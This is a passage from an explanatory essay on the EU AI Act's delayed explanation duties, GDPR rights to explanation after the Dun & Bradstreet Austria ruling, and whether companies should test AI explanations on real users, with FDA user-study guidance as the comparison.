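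In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Article 13 was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. It will now apply to them from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with it yet.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, except for certain listed parts. Those parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 could argue that credit scoring is already in Annex III, and the bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

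The bank can also point out that, for high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the Act will apply only if their design later changes significantly. On that wording, a credit model that a private bank bought in 2026 and never redesigned might stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### A refusal over €10 a month

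Applicants in the EU have an older right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the score was produced, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that saying more would reveal a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had added nothing to its answer,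 so the customer went back to court.

The new court appointed an expert, who recommended disclosing the data behind the score, the mathematical formula, the value the customer had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The company would also have to list other scores it had calculated in the six months before and after. Many phone customers could not have used this information to check the score, although a statistician could have.

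The Court of Justice set a standard that depends more on the reader. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

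The explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision, so a persuasive letter that leaves her unable to spot a mistake would not be enough. But the Court did not require companies to test explanations on anyone. Officials and judges decide whether an explanation is intelligible. They are unusual readers because they have legal training and practice reading difficult documents. In this case, a court and a city authority disagreed about whether the same short answer was good enough.

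A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it overlaps with the GDPR. The main advantage of Article 86 is that it also covers decisions in which a person takes part. If a loan officer makes a real decision with the help of a score, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR but could have one under Article 86.

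| Rule | Who should be able to understand | Does it apply in December 2026? | Does it call for tests on those people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | People who operate the device | Yes, as a recommendation | Yes, for critical tasks |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organizations that use the system | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by the decision | Formally yes, but its reach is unclear | No |
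| GDPR, as interpreted in 2025 | People affected by a fully automated decision | Yes | No |

The EU does not require evidence that a bank's own staff understand explanations either. Since July 2026, it has required providers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### How a company could cite a user study

Suppose a device manufacturer submits a report to FDA on a study in which 15 emergency doctors read X-rays with heatmaps and none made a serious error. An official should ask how often the AI was wrong during the test, because doctors who see only correct advice, like those in the experiment with arrows, have no chance to follow bad advice. The official should also ask who the doctors were. If they were senior doctors at a teaching hospital who had just spent an hour learning about heatmaps, they do not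 represent a junior doctor on a night shift. FDA recommends that participants get about as much training as real users will get, which may be none.

European companies may also offer user studies as evidence, though they do not have to. A firm that sells credit models could cite one to show that its scores are easy to interpret, as Article 13 will require. The right participants would be the bank employees who will use the model. A study of data scientists would not be a good substitute, and it might not produce a favorable result, given how badly the specialists in Kaur and colleagues' study read their charts.

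If the bank has to defend a refusal letter, the relevant people to study are applicants. An official could reasonably ask whether the sample included people with little education, people who speak the language poorly and people who rarely deal with banks. A lack of complaints from customers who received explanations would be weak evidence about other applicants, because under both EU rules people have to ask for an explanation, and those who ask are probably more confident than those who don't.

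The Court's standard suggests a better test. The bank could show applicants refusal letters based on files they have seen, some of which contain a mistake, such as an income with a digit missing. It would then count how many people noticed the mistake and could say what they would dispute. Testing fifteen people from each important group would reveal the most common misunderstandings, but it would not support a claim that 80% of applicants understand the letter. If 12 out of 15 people understand it, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

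### The case against stricter duties to test

A rule that requires testing for each group of users can quickly become expensive, and the testing takes time. Testing four groups of 15 requires 60 people, some of whom may be hard to find. Large companies can spread the cost over many customers, but a small firm may have to delay its only product. If the product is useful, the delay also harms the people it would have helped.

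The EU has accepted arguments of this kind. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because keeping the original date could raise costs significantly. It relaxed the AI literacy duty partly because strict obligations particularly burdened smaller firms. Adding a requirement for large experiments on every explanation would be an odd response to these problems.

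A duty like FDA's would be much lighter than that. FDA chose 15 participants as a practical minimum, to find most design flaws without using too many resources. It also recommends informal tests during development, when problems are cheaper to fix, and asks for validation data only where the risk justifies it. The EU could take the same approach to explanations of refused loans and rejected job applications, and exempt film recommendations. If Dun & Bradstreet had asked 15 people to read its answer about "equal weighting" and say why the customer had been refused, they would very probably have failed. The test would not have settled the argument about trade secrets, but the company would have learned in an afternoon that its answer explained very little.

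Critics could still object that a minimum number encourages box-ticking. A company can recruit the 15 easiest people to find, watch them succeed and present the result as proof that "users" understand. A minimum number doesn't prevent this, so the FDA model works only if officials check how the company chose its participants. Those checks take time and expertise that some authorities lack.

Some firms can save money by limiting their claims to certain users. The FDA does not require a manufacturer to design for people with certain physical limitations if the label explains what abilities users need. The seller of a credit model could likewise state that it had tested the explanations only on experienced loan officers. The bank has less freedom with its refusal letters, because it cannot limit its explanations to applicants who resemble the people in its study.
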